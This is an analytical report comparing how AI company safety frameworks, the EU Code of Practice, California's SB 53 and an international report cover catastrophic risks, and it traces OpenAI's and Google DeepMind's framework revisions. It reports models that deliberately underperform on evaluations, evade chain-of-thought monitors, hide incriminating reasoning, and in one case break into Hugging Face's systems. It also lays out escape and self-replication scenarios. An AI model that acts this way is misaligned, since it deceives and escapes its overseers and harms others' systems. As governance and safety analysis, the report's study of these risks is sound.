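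Two of the top three scores need particular caution. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as disclosed in the study. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. Version 3 removed the company's promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also grades companies on their technical research and governance, gives some support to the top of SaferAI's ranking. It puts Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first on risk assessment. OpenAI also led SaferAI's study on identifying and analysing risks. The index gives failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral AI. Only xAI appears in SaferAI's study, because the other two had published no framework. Comparing only published frameworks therefore leaves out some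 of the companies with the lowest grades.

### The EU Code's four risks

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also follow a structured process to identify other large-scale risks from its model. Companies' own frameworks scored close to zero on this step.

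For each of the four risks, the company defines risk levels by what the model can do and, if it chooses, by what the model is inclined to do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must not go ahead if it isn't. On the five-level scale, the Code's treatment of all four risks counts as binding, although each company still chooses its own cut-off.

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. They submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need not publish them in full. Mistral could therefore have a framework that satisfies the Code but has never been seen by outsiders.

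### SB 53 and fines for broken promises

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage only if it comes about in one of three ways. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The definition does not include harmful manipulation or cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help.

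SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to recognise these risks, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require the developer to stop if a risk exceeds such a level. On the five-level scale, it therefore requires a threshold but not a binding commitment.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" remains legally unclear. The fine makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will test its models for sabotage every three months, and another writes that it may test for sabotage where appropriate. If neither runs a test for a year, only the first has clearly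 broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the second company's wording, even though SaferAI would give the first company a higher score.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this does little about a company that never ran a test and doesn't mention it.

A year after SB 53 passed, California is still settling basic questions about how to apply it. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, lists several, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research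 and so speed up their own improvement.

Their report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, so the fair test of the law is whether officials learn things that companies would not otherwise have told them. The report gives useful guidance for that work but does not measure results. Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

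### The international scientific report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise from the most advanced models, and omits subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered. It has a section on each of eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on people's ability to make their own choices.

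Bengio and colleagues find that most company frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority add other subjects. For example, the chipmaker NVIDIA includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. The frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent, even though such images are already common.

The report shares contributors with the other two assessments, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among fully independent assessments would be. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the report's chapters and is the second author of SaferAI's study. Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the report and helped write *Trust but Verify*.

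### What governments have written about

Researchers at MIT and CSET used a language model to classify government documents on AI by the risks they cover. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 texts from CSET's AGORA archive, according to CSET. An update covers more than 1,000 documents that were in the archive on March 23, 2026. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the model gives a document 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it sets out measures in detail.

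The documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failures, unreliability, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that regulators may write more about risks that resemble ones they already regulate, such as privacy breaches.

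Six documents are a small sample for judging a model's work on a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still running a systematic validation study when it published the update. According to the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier presentation of the results, the model misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the category's high rank is unreliable. The model also tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely contains the language of governance. This error overstates coverage, so it cannot explain why some risks hardly appear at all.

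Most of the archive consists of US federal documents, so it represents US federal policy reasonably well but other countries poorly. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The category closest to alignment risk, AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, appears in 38 of them (6%), and ten of those describe measures in detail. By comparison, 332 mention security weaknesses and 251 mention the dangers of competition between developers.

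These counts show how much attention a risk receives, not how well the law protects people from it. They include bills that never passed, and a one-page notice counts as much as a major executive order. They leave out state laws such as SB 53, as well as general laws on fraud or product safety that apply to AI without naming it. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of symbolic governance, in which officials acknowledge a risk without creating anything enforceable, but they rightly add that the length of a passage cannot prove this is happening.

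### A smaller study that includes companies

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored company frameworks and government documents on the same scale. Franklin chose 21 prominent documents, including the EU AI Act and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and rated each on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for not addressing a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight broad categories, 58% of document-category pairs were at the bottom level and 2% were at the top.

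In the category "alignment and control", Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 2.3, higher than the EU AI Act's 1.3. On economic risks, Anthropic scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind zero. Franklin argues that companies write well about risks they must manage to keep releasing products, and say little about risks they contribute to, such as market concentration. Franklin also offers a more innocent explanation that would produce the same scores: all authors write about risks they have the tools to manage. A company can test a model for deception, but responding to mass unemployment takes a labour ministry.

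SaferAI and Franklin scored Anthropic's policy very differently because they used different criteria. Franklin's score of 2.3 out of 3 is 77%, while SaferAI gave the policy no more than 22% for its safeguards against loss of control. Franklin gave 2 points for any specific provision, including a recommended practice, whereas SaferAI wanted the company to specify its safeguards in advance and show that they would work. A framework can therefore cover alignment risk extensively but include little that would contain it. Franklin's detailed results support this, since "alignment and control" had the highest average of the eight categories, but monitoring for deceptive alignment was among eleven narrower subjects with almost no coverage in any of the 21 documents.

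Franklin alone chose the documents, the list of risks and the scale, so the exact averages deserve little weight. However, the passages behind each score are published for others to check. The scale also rates each document separately, which hides how they work together. For example, no company framework can score 3 because none can enforce itself, but in California a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

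### Coverage by type of document

The table applies the five coverage levels to seven risks. The company column shows how many of the twelve frameworks include each risk, according to Bengio and colleagues' list. The last column shows how many federal documents mention each one, according to Hung and colleagues' count. In the two legal columns, "binding" and "given a threshold" mean that the company must write the threshold, not that a government has chosen one.

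| Risk | Twelve company frameworks, 2025 | EU Code | SB 53 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 684 US federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mostly given a threshold (11 list it) | Binding | Given a threshold | Named | Named in 112 or 160, together with cyberattacks |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly given a threshold (11 list them) | Binding | Given a threshold if the model acts without human oversight | Named | Counted with weapons |
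| Loss of control | From absent to given a threshold (3, 6 or 9 list it) | Binding | Given a threshold | Named | Named in 38 |
| Harmful manipulation | Mostly absent (3 list it) | Binding | Absent | Named | Named in 130, together with surveillance |
| Automated AI research | Given a threshold in about half (6 list it) | Binding as a source of loss of control | Absent | Named | Not counted separately |
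| Conflict or collusion between AI agents | Absent | Named at most | Absent | Named | Named in 9 |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Named at most | Absent | No section of its own | Named in 21 |

The uncertainty about weapons arises because the federal study's appendix appears to swap the descriptions of two categories, one for fraud and one for weapons and cyberattacks. One category has 112 documents and the other has 160, but the apparent swap makes it unclear which is which.

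### Loss of control, column by column

Three of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, list loss of control or misalignment as a risk. Another three, Microsoft, Magic and G42, list autonomy, meaning a model's ability to operate or copy itself without people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon list neither of these but do list AI that automates AI research. Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere list none of the three. The share of companies that cover loss of control is therefore a quarter, or three quarters if autonomy and automated AI research count as forms of it.

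SaferAI's definition gives the higher figure, but for alignment risk the true figure is closer to six than to nine. A threshold for automated research measures how much a model speeds up a laboratory, not whether the model would resist correction. SaferAI's definition still has some justification, because AI systems that rapidly improve their successors could advance faster than people can check them.

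Coverage drops quickly further along the scale. Among the frameworks that set a threshold, Google DeepMind's explicitly has no acceptance criterion for misalignment, and xAI's gives a figure for unacceptable harm from misuse but none for loss of control. Median coverage of safeguards is also low, at 6%, so the typical company framework recognises the risk but doesn't specify what would make it tolerable.

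The laws and reports use "loss of control" for different events. Suppose an agent copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a day, harming nobody before engineers find and delete it. Under the EU Code, the company should have assessed this risk, because people could no longer reliably shut the model down. Under SB 53, the escape matters as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably have contributed to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Bengio and colleagues would not call it loss of control, because they reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A company that adopts the narrowest of these definitions can leave out the small escapes that would give the earliest warning.

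Bengio and colleagues also say that a full treatment would have to cover three conditions for people to lose control of a model. The model needs the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing. Capability thresholds address only the first. A company could address the third without scientific advances by limiting what a model can access. The second is harder to address because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

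Their report gives companies some excuse for vague thresholds, since it finds that nobody can yet say with confidence how likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards should be mandatory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the government's Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists assessing this risk among its research priorities.

The excuse that loss of control is a remote danger has become weaker. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause it. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that once hypothetical risks had become serious and documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. Those incidents fall well short of permanent loss of control, but they involve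 some of the abilities that the earlier report found missing.

The US federal government has written little about alignment risk, and its 38 documents are consistent with Franklin's finding that companies have written the strongest text on alignment. But Europe and California both require companies to address the risk, so a company operating in either place cannot say that no government has asked it to do so.

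### Risks that only companies leave out

Whether governments also omit a risk helps show why companies do. If a law requires companies to assess a risk and their frameworks leave it out, the reason must lie with the companies. If nobody covers the risk, the cost to companies is one of several possible explanations, as is the difficulty of the subject.

Harmful manipulation is the closest to a risk that only companies leave out. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess it and the international report has a section on it, but among companies, only Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42 list it. But SB 53 also leaves it out, and some of the frameworks predate the Code, which was published in July 2025. A company that had signed the Code and still left manipulation out of later versions of its framework would have less of an excuse. The search for new risks is a similar omission, because the Code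 requires one and companies had almost never promised it.

Of 684 federal documents, 9 mention risks from interactions between AI agents and 21 mention the concentration of power. For each risk, only one document goes into detail. Both risks were already known, since they are standard categories in the MIT list, and the 272 experts in a survey that Hung and colleagues used considered several sectors of the economy highly vulnerable to the first. Governments have no commercial product to protect, so their omissions suggest that a risk can be left out of official documents simply because it is hard to define or because nobody is clearly responsible for it.

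That inference would be stronger if governments and companies had drawn up their lists independently. CSIS found that American laws largely mirror industry practice, so a risk that companies left out of their frameworks for their own reasons could be missing from the laws too. An omission shared by both therefore weakens the case for strategic ignorance but doesn't rule it out.

Half of the companies list automated AI research as a risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Companies have a reason to leave it out, because they want to speed up AI research and a threshold for it could restrict their most valuable work. That half of them include it anyway is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies leave out any risk that would be against their interests to admit. However, a company can list the risk and still avoid most of the restriction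 by setting the threshold very high.

### Whether a plan should match a survey

All of these comparisons set a plan for action beside a longer list. Companies can object that the two serve different purposes. A company's plan for catastrophes need not discuss every harm that AI might cause, just as a hospital's fire plan need not cover food poisoning. A company also has no power to manage some of the risks on academic lists. For example, it cannot retrain a country's workforce, and promising in its framework to study unemployment would not make anyone safer.

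Average scores are especially unfair to documents that cover few risks. On Franklin's scale, a law that fully regulated six of the 29 kinds of risk, with every provision enforced, but omitted the rest would average 0.62. That is slightly below the average for the 21 real documents, most of which include no enforcement.

The objection is weaker for the severe harms that frameworks are meant to limit, and loss of control is one of the clearest examples. A company cannot justify leaving it out by saying that it belongs in somebody else's plan, as it could with unemployment, because nobody else can examine the model before the company starts using it. Companies have also begun to use frameworks to show regulators that they comply with the law, so outsiders may fairly expect the frameworks to cover what the law covers.

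A short list of risks can still be good if the company explains how it chose them. Surveys are useful as lists of candidates, each of which the company should either manage or reject with a reason. Giving a one-sentence reason takes almost no research or time, so immature science doesn't excuse leaving it out. The minimum is even clearer for signatories of the EU Code, which have already agreed that manipulation and loss of control belong on their lists.

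## OpenAI: two documents with different lists of risks

OpenAI has two documents on severe risks from its models. It published the Preparedness Framework, its own policy, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European and Californian law. The Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, which OpenAI has removed from the Preparedness Framework.

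### The 2023 list

In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated each one low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if every rating was high or lower.

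On OpenAI's persuasion scale, a model rated medium could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and one rated high could match someone who changes opinion across a whole country. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, an ability OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

OpenAI also classified its tests for deception under persuasion. One sample test checked whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. Another checked whether employees would run code in which the model had hidden a backdoor, as it had been told to do.

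The model autonomy category covered much of what companies now call loss of control. A model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction, escape from OpenAI's systems, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI promised to stop developing such a model's abilities until safeguards reduced the risk. That promise is a binding commitment on the five-level scale, and strategic ignorance does not easily explain why OpenAI made it before any law required one. However, this version of the framework was a trial, and OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

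The framework had only one sentence on alignment itself, in which OpenAI said it would need "dependable evidence" that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's forum post on the later version, calls this sentence "extremely frustrating".

### The April 2025 rewrite

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also adds a list of five research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For these five, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on ways to measure the risk, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Persuasion is on neither list.

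OpenAI split the old autonomy category and kept self-improvement as a tracked risk, because a rapid acceleration in AI research could be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

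OpenAI moved autonomous replication to the research list because it considered the threat models for this risk too immature. If a model gained this ability, OpenAI now plans to make replication a tracked category again, whereas in 2023 it planned to halt development. On the five-level scale, the risk fell from "binding" to "named". The research category excludes replication that depends on abilities OpenAI already tracks, so the gap is smaller than it looks. For example, a model that escaped by hacking would still fall under cybersecurity.

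OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb would also need fissile material.

The forum critic preferred the new version's treatment of alignment because OpenAI now discusses misaligned models operating inside the company. But the critic found the proposed safeguards inadequate and noted that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that they work.

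Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared version 2 with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT list. They concluded that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them. OpenAI researches the risk of AI pursuing its own goals but does not evaluate it systematically. The count of 21 makes the framework look worse than it is, because it includes toxic content and inequality.

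Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework "requests" evaluations without "demanding" any, because the chief executive can bypass them. They define a demand as something nobody can bypass, a standard that almost no company policy could meet. More usefully, they report that the chief executive, or a designee, appoints the safety advisers, controls their resources and can reject their advice. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

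### Five tests for tracking a risk

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes five tests, which were partly inspired by Meta's framework. OpenAI doesn't make clear which test each missing risk fails, so the table shows the tests applied to deceptive alignment and persuasion, using OpenAI's definitions.

| Test | What a risk needs to pass | Deceptive alignment | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
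| Plausible | A causal path from the model's ability to severe harm | Passes | Passes |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful | Partly passes |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes if it leads to loss of control | Disputed |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale, by that actor or at that cost | Passes | Passes on cost |
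| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Depends on whether engineers find it in time | Usually fails |

OpenAI itself describes a plausible path from deceptive alignment to harm. It warns that a model able to get around its sandbox and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Such a model would also be a new kind of actor, because no AI system in 2021 could have done this.

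A model's inclination to deceive is hard to measure. Testers can instruct a model to deceive them and see how well it does, but this measures only its ability. A model that behaves well just because it recognises a test would produce the same result as an honest one.

OpenAI gives another possible reason for leaving such risks untracked. It says some abilities on its research list do not cause direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. For example, a model that deceives its monitors does no damage until it uses the deception to do something else undetected, such as a cyberattack. This is a reasonable way to sort risks, but it leaves deception to be addressed under other categories, so how well OpenAI covers it depends on what those categories require.

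Persuasion is easier to measure. OpenAI had already proposed comparing how much human-written and AI-written articles change people's political beliefs. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI had also rated its o1 model medium for persuasion before release. Such measurements are imperfect, because changing a volunteer's opinion in an experiment is much easier than changing an election result. Persuasion also passes the "net new" test on cost, because OpenAI was originally concerned that models could produce persuasive content almost for free.

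The last test is the hardest for persuasion to pass, because an influence campaign usually takes weeks or months and journalists and officials can respond to it. But if a campaign helped someone take power and abolish elections, the damage might be impossible to undo. So whether persuasion passes depends on which of these outcomes OpenAI has in mind.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because its rules for model behaviour already prohibited political manipulation, it investigated influence operations, and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies.

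The reference to severe harm does not explain why OpenAI changed its mind about persuasion. In 2023 it already set the bar at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". Version 2 keeps the financial figure but changes "many" to "thousands". Under the earlier definition, OpenAI had included persuasion on a list it described as the minimal set of warning signs for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

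Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the next day that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates OpenAI's position, which was only that the risk belonged under other policies. But those policies have no persuasion threshold that would stop a release, so moving the risk there still weakened the commitment in practice.

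In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had not even made the research list. Mowshowitz agreed that society needs to respond to many aspects of the problem, but argued that OpenAI should still prepare for a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything. Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, because other companies' frameworks had mostly left it out.

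Parts of the old category survived. Deceiving the people who oversee a model now falls under "undermining safeguards", and tricking people during a cyberattack falls under "long-range autonomy". The parts that disappeared mainly covered risks to the public. The loss for alignment risk is therefore smaller than the removal of the whole category suggests, although the surviving parts are now only research subjects.

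OpenAI also had a commercial reason to remove the persuasion threshold. Under the 2023 rules, it could not have released a model that still rated high for persuasion after safeguards, and o1 already rated medium. Customers want models that write well, and persuasive writing is hard to separate from good writing, so the threshold might have been expensive to keep. That overlap is also a legitimate objection to the threshold, because a warning is not very useful if ordinary improvements in writing set it off. OpenAI did not give this reason, and its published explanation does not show whether it affected the decision.

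OpenAI had defined persuasion as a risk, proposed tests for it and rated at least one model on it, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for removing it. OpenAI knew enough to keep studying persuasion, whatever it decided about tracking it.

### When a risk cannot be measured

The "measurable" test could become circular. A company does not track a risk it cannot measure. No release then depends on measuring that risk, so managers have less reason to fund better measurements. The risk stays unmeasurable, and the company can leave it untracked indefinitely without deciding that it is unimportant.

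There is still a good case for the test. Suppose OpenAI set the threshold for deceptive alignment at "the model has hidden aims". If testers found no hidden aims, they would have to report that the model was below the threshold, though it might have hidden them well. Every release would come with a reassuring but nearly meaningless result. Admitting that no adequate test for deceptive alignment exists would be more honest, and would let staff work on risks they can measure.

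OpenAI's research list is meant to get risks measured before they qualify for tracking. This seems to have worked at least partly for deception. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI was therefore studying the risk seriously even though its framework did not track it.

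OpenAI has also begun testing what its models are inclined to do. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. That makes Astra harder to read and its clean result less convincing. The tests weaken the claim that deception cannot be measured, but they do not yet measure what an unsupervised model would do.

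A company can also act on a risk without measuring it directly. OpenAI's planned response to sandbagging includes assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true abilities. For misalignment, OpenAI uses cybersecurity ability as a trigger because it is easier to measure than hidden aims. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity must have safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely within the company. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra, the first model it rated Critical, and required protections against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

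So a risk can have binding rules without being tracked as its own category, but those rules do not cover every case. A model that reached High in self-improvement but not in cybersecurity could be well placed to tamper with its successors, yet the only safeguards listed for High in self-improvement are security controls. A report on misalignment safeguards appears elsewhere as a "potential response" for models that reach High in any category. Requiring that report would close much of the gap without anyone having to measure deceptive alignment.

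### The search for unknown risks

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It asked its Preparedness team to look for new categories of risk and make the case for adding them. The team was to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The sample scorecard of model risks included a row for "unknown unknowns" with an illustrative rating of low, though it is hard to see how anyone could rate a risk that nobody had identified.

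The workstream is missing from version 2, as SaferAI's study noted. In its place, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts, and says it reviews the tracked categories periodically. OpenAI may consider this the same work under another name. But version 2 no longer makes a particular team responsible for searching, and its list of key changes mentions giving less priority to safety drills but doesn't mention the workstream.

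What happened to the team is also disputed, and is harder to establish than the missing duty. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A company can underestimate even a risk on its list. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity, so a search for new risk categories would not by itself have prevented the breach.

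### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as the EU Code. Its threshold for harm is close to SB 53's and much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
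| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research list | On the list, with further research promised |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked under autonomy | Tracked | Part of the loss-of-control tiers |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked under autonomy | Research list | Part of loss of control, exploratory |
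| Deceiving overseers | Tested under persuasion | Research list | Part of loss of control, exploratory |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | On the list, with no tiers |
| Unknown risks | Dedicated workstream | General assessment | General assessment |

The three loss-of-control tiers are based on how well a model performs tasks and how well it can deceive. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks, but not as well as a human expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. For example, it might underperform slightly on a test when told to.

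A Tier 2 model works roughly as well as an expert on long and complex projects. It can also reliably evade several detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. It could hide a weakness in software well enough to survive an expert's review.

A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether it is evading human control. It might also acquire money or computing power while people actively try to stop it.

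Combining the two abilities makes some models hard to place. OpenAI does not explain which tier applies to a model that writes software better than any human expert but is poor at deception, or to one that is average at programming but excellent at deception. The tiers also describe only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do.

Testing for Tier 3 is also difficult because a model that could evade all monitoring might hide this ability from testers. The phrase "rule out" helps because it lets OpenAI assign the tier when its monitors are inadequate, even if it hasn't caught the model evading them. This only works if OpenAI is willing to treat its own uncertainty as a reason to assign the tier. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out.

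OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. It does not assign specific safeguards to each tier. Its general rule is not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it gives no figure or condition that defines unacceptable risk for loss of control. Loss of control is therefore rated "given a threshold" on the five-level scale.

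The missing consequences matter in a case like Astra's. Its ability to evade monitors resembles part of Tier 2, but OpenAI found that it succeeded only sometimes on sabotage tasks, and OpenAI's safety overview does not assign it a tier. Even if Astra had reached Tier 2, the document does not specify what OpenAI would have had to do next.

Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and calls its approach exploratory because the field is new. It does not mention that it had published four levels of persuasion more than two years earlier. OpenAI could not simply have reused those levels, because they measured how convincing a piece of content was and the new category concerns organised campaigns, but they would have been a starting point.

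OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts and an audience as well as persuasive text, and monitoring can find a network of fake accounts that no laboratory test would reveal. It is less useful against a model that manipulates OpenAI's own staff before release.

### What the law seems to have changed

OpenAI reused the Preparedness Framework's existing thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, in places almost word for word. The top cybersecurity tier, for instance, is the old Critical threshold. OpenAI had to write new tiers for loss of control, which it defined by combining the EU's concern about directing and shutting down a model with California's list of crimes such as murder and theft. Legal duties therefore influenced both the list of risks and its wording.

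The clearest evidence is manipulation, which only the new document lists. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document on May 28, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it did not restore persuasion to the framework. Both lists applied to the same models on the same day, so newer science or stronger models cannot easily explain the difference. European law is the most likely reason, because the EU Code requires companies to cover manipulation and SB 53 does not.

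The law's effect on OpenAI's coverage of loss of control is harder to isolate. In the thirteen months between version 2 and the legal framework, models became more capable and tests for deception improved. OpenAI had also committed to further research on several of these risks and said some could become tracked categories. It might have written similar tiers without a legal duty, perhaps later or in a different document.

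Besides the law, later events put pressure on OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence of Astra's hacking ability, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. It also tightened its rules for training and monitoring models, adding specific requirements within weeks of the embarrassing incident, while the legal framework had led mostly to exploratory tiers.

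The public text may also understate what regulators receive. For the EU, the Frontier Governance Framework only summarizes a longer safety document, which could contain manipulation tiers that outsiders cannot see. In California, however, it is the official framework under SB 53, so fines for breaking a framework probably apply to its general promises. They probably do not apply to the stricter rule in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which covers fewer risks but requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards.

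In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It rated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, two weeks after announcing that a revision was still to come. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still working on a framework for its newer training practices. No law requires OpenAI to include manipulation or deception in the revised Preparedness Framework, so the risks it chooses to track there will be better evidence of its priorities than the legal document is.

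## Google DeepMind: deceptive alignment from absence to a tracked threshold

Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, with two thresholds, to its safety framework in February 2025, two months before OpenAI put the deception of overseers on its research list. It has rewritten that section twice since. In July 2026, its *Frontier Safety* page still listed version 3.1, from April, as the latest, and the company was using that version's system of levels in October.

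| Version | Date | Where misalignment appears | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | A possible future addition | Named |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Its own section, with two thresholds | Given a threshold |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | The same two thresholds, as illustrations | Given a threshold, but only just |
| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | One threshold, in a joint category with automated AI research | Given a threshold, and close to binding |

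### Version 1.0: misuse first

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI had treated a similar ability as a danger in itself, but Google DeepMind counted even this as a misuse risk because it was concerned about what bad actors might do with such a model.

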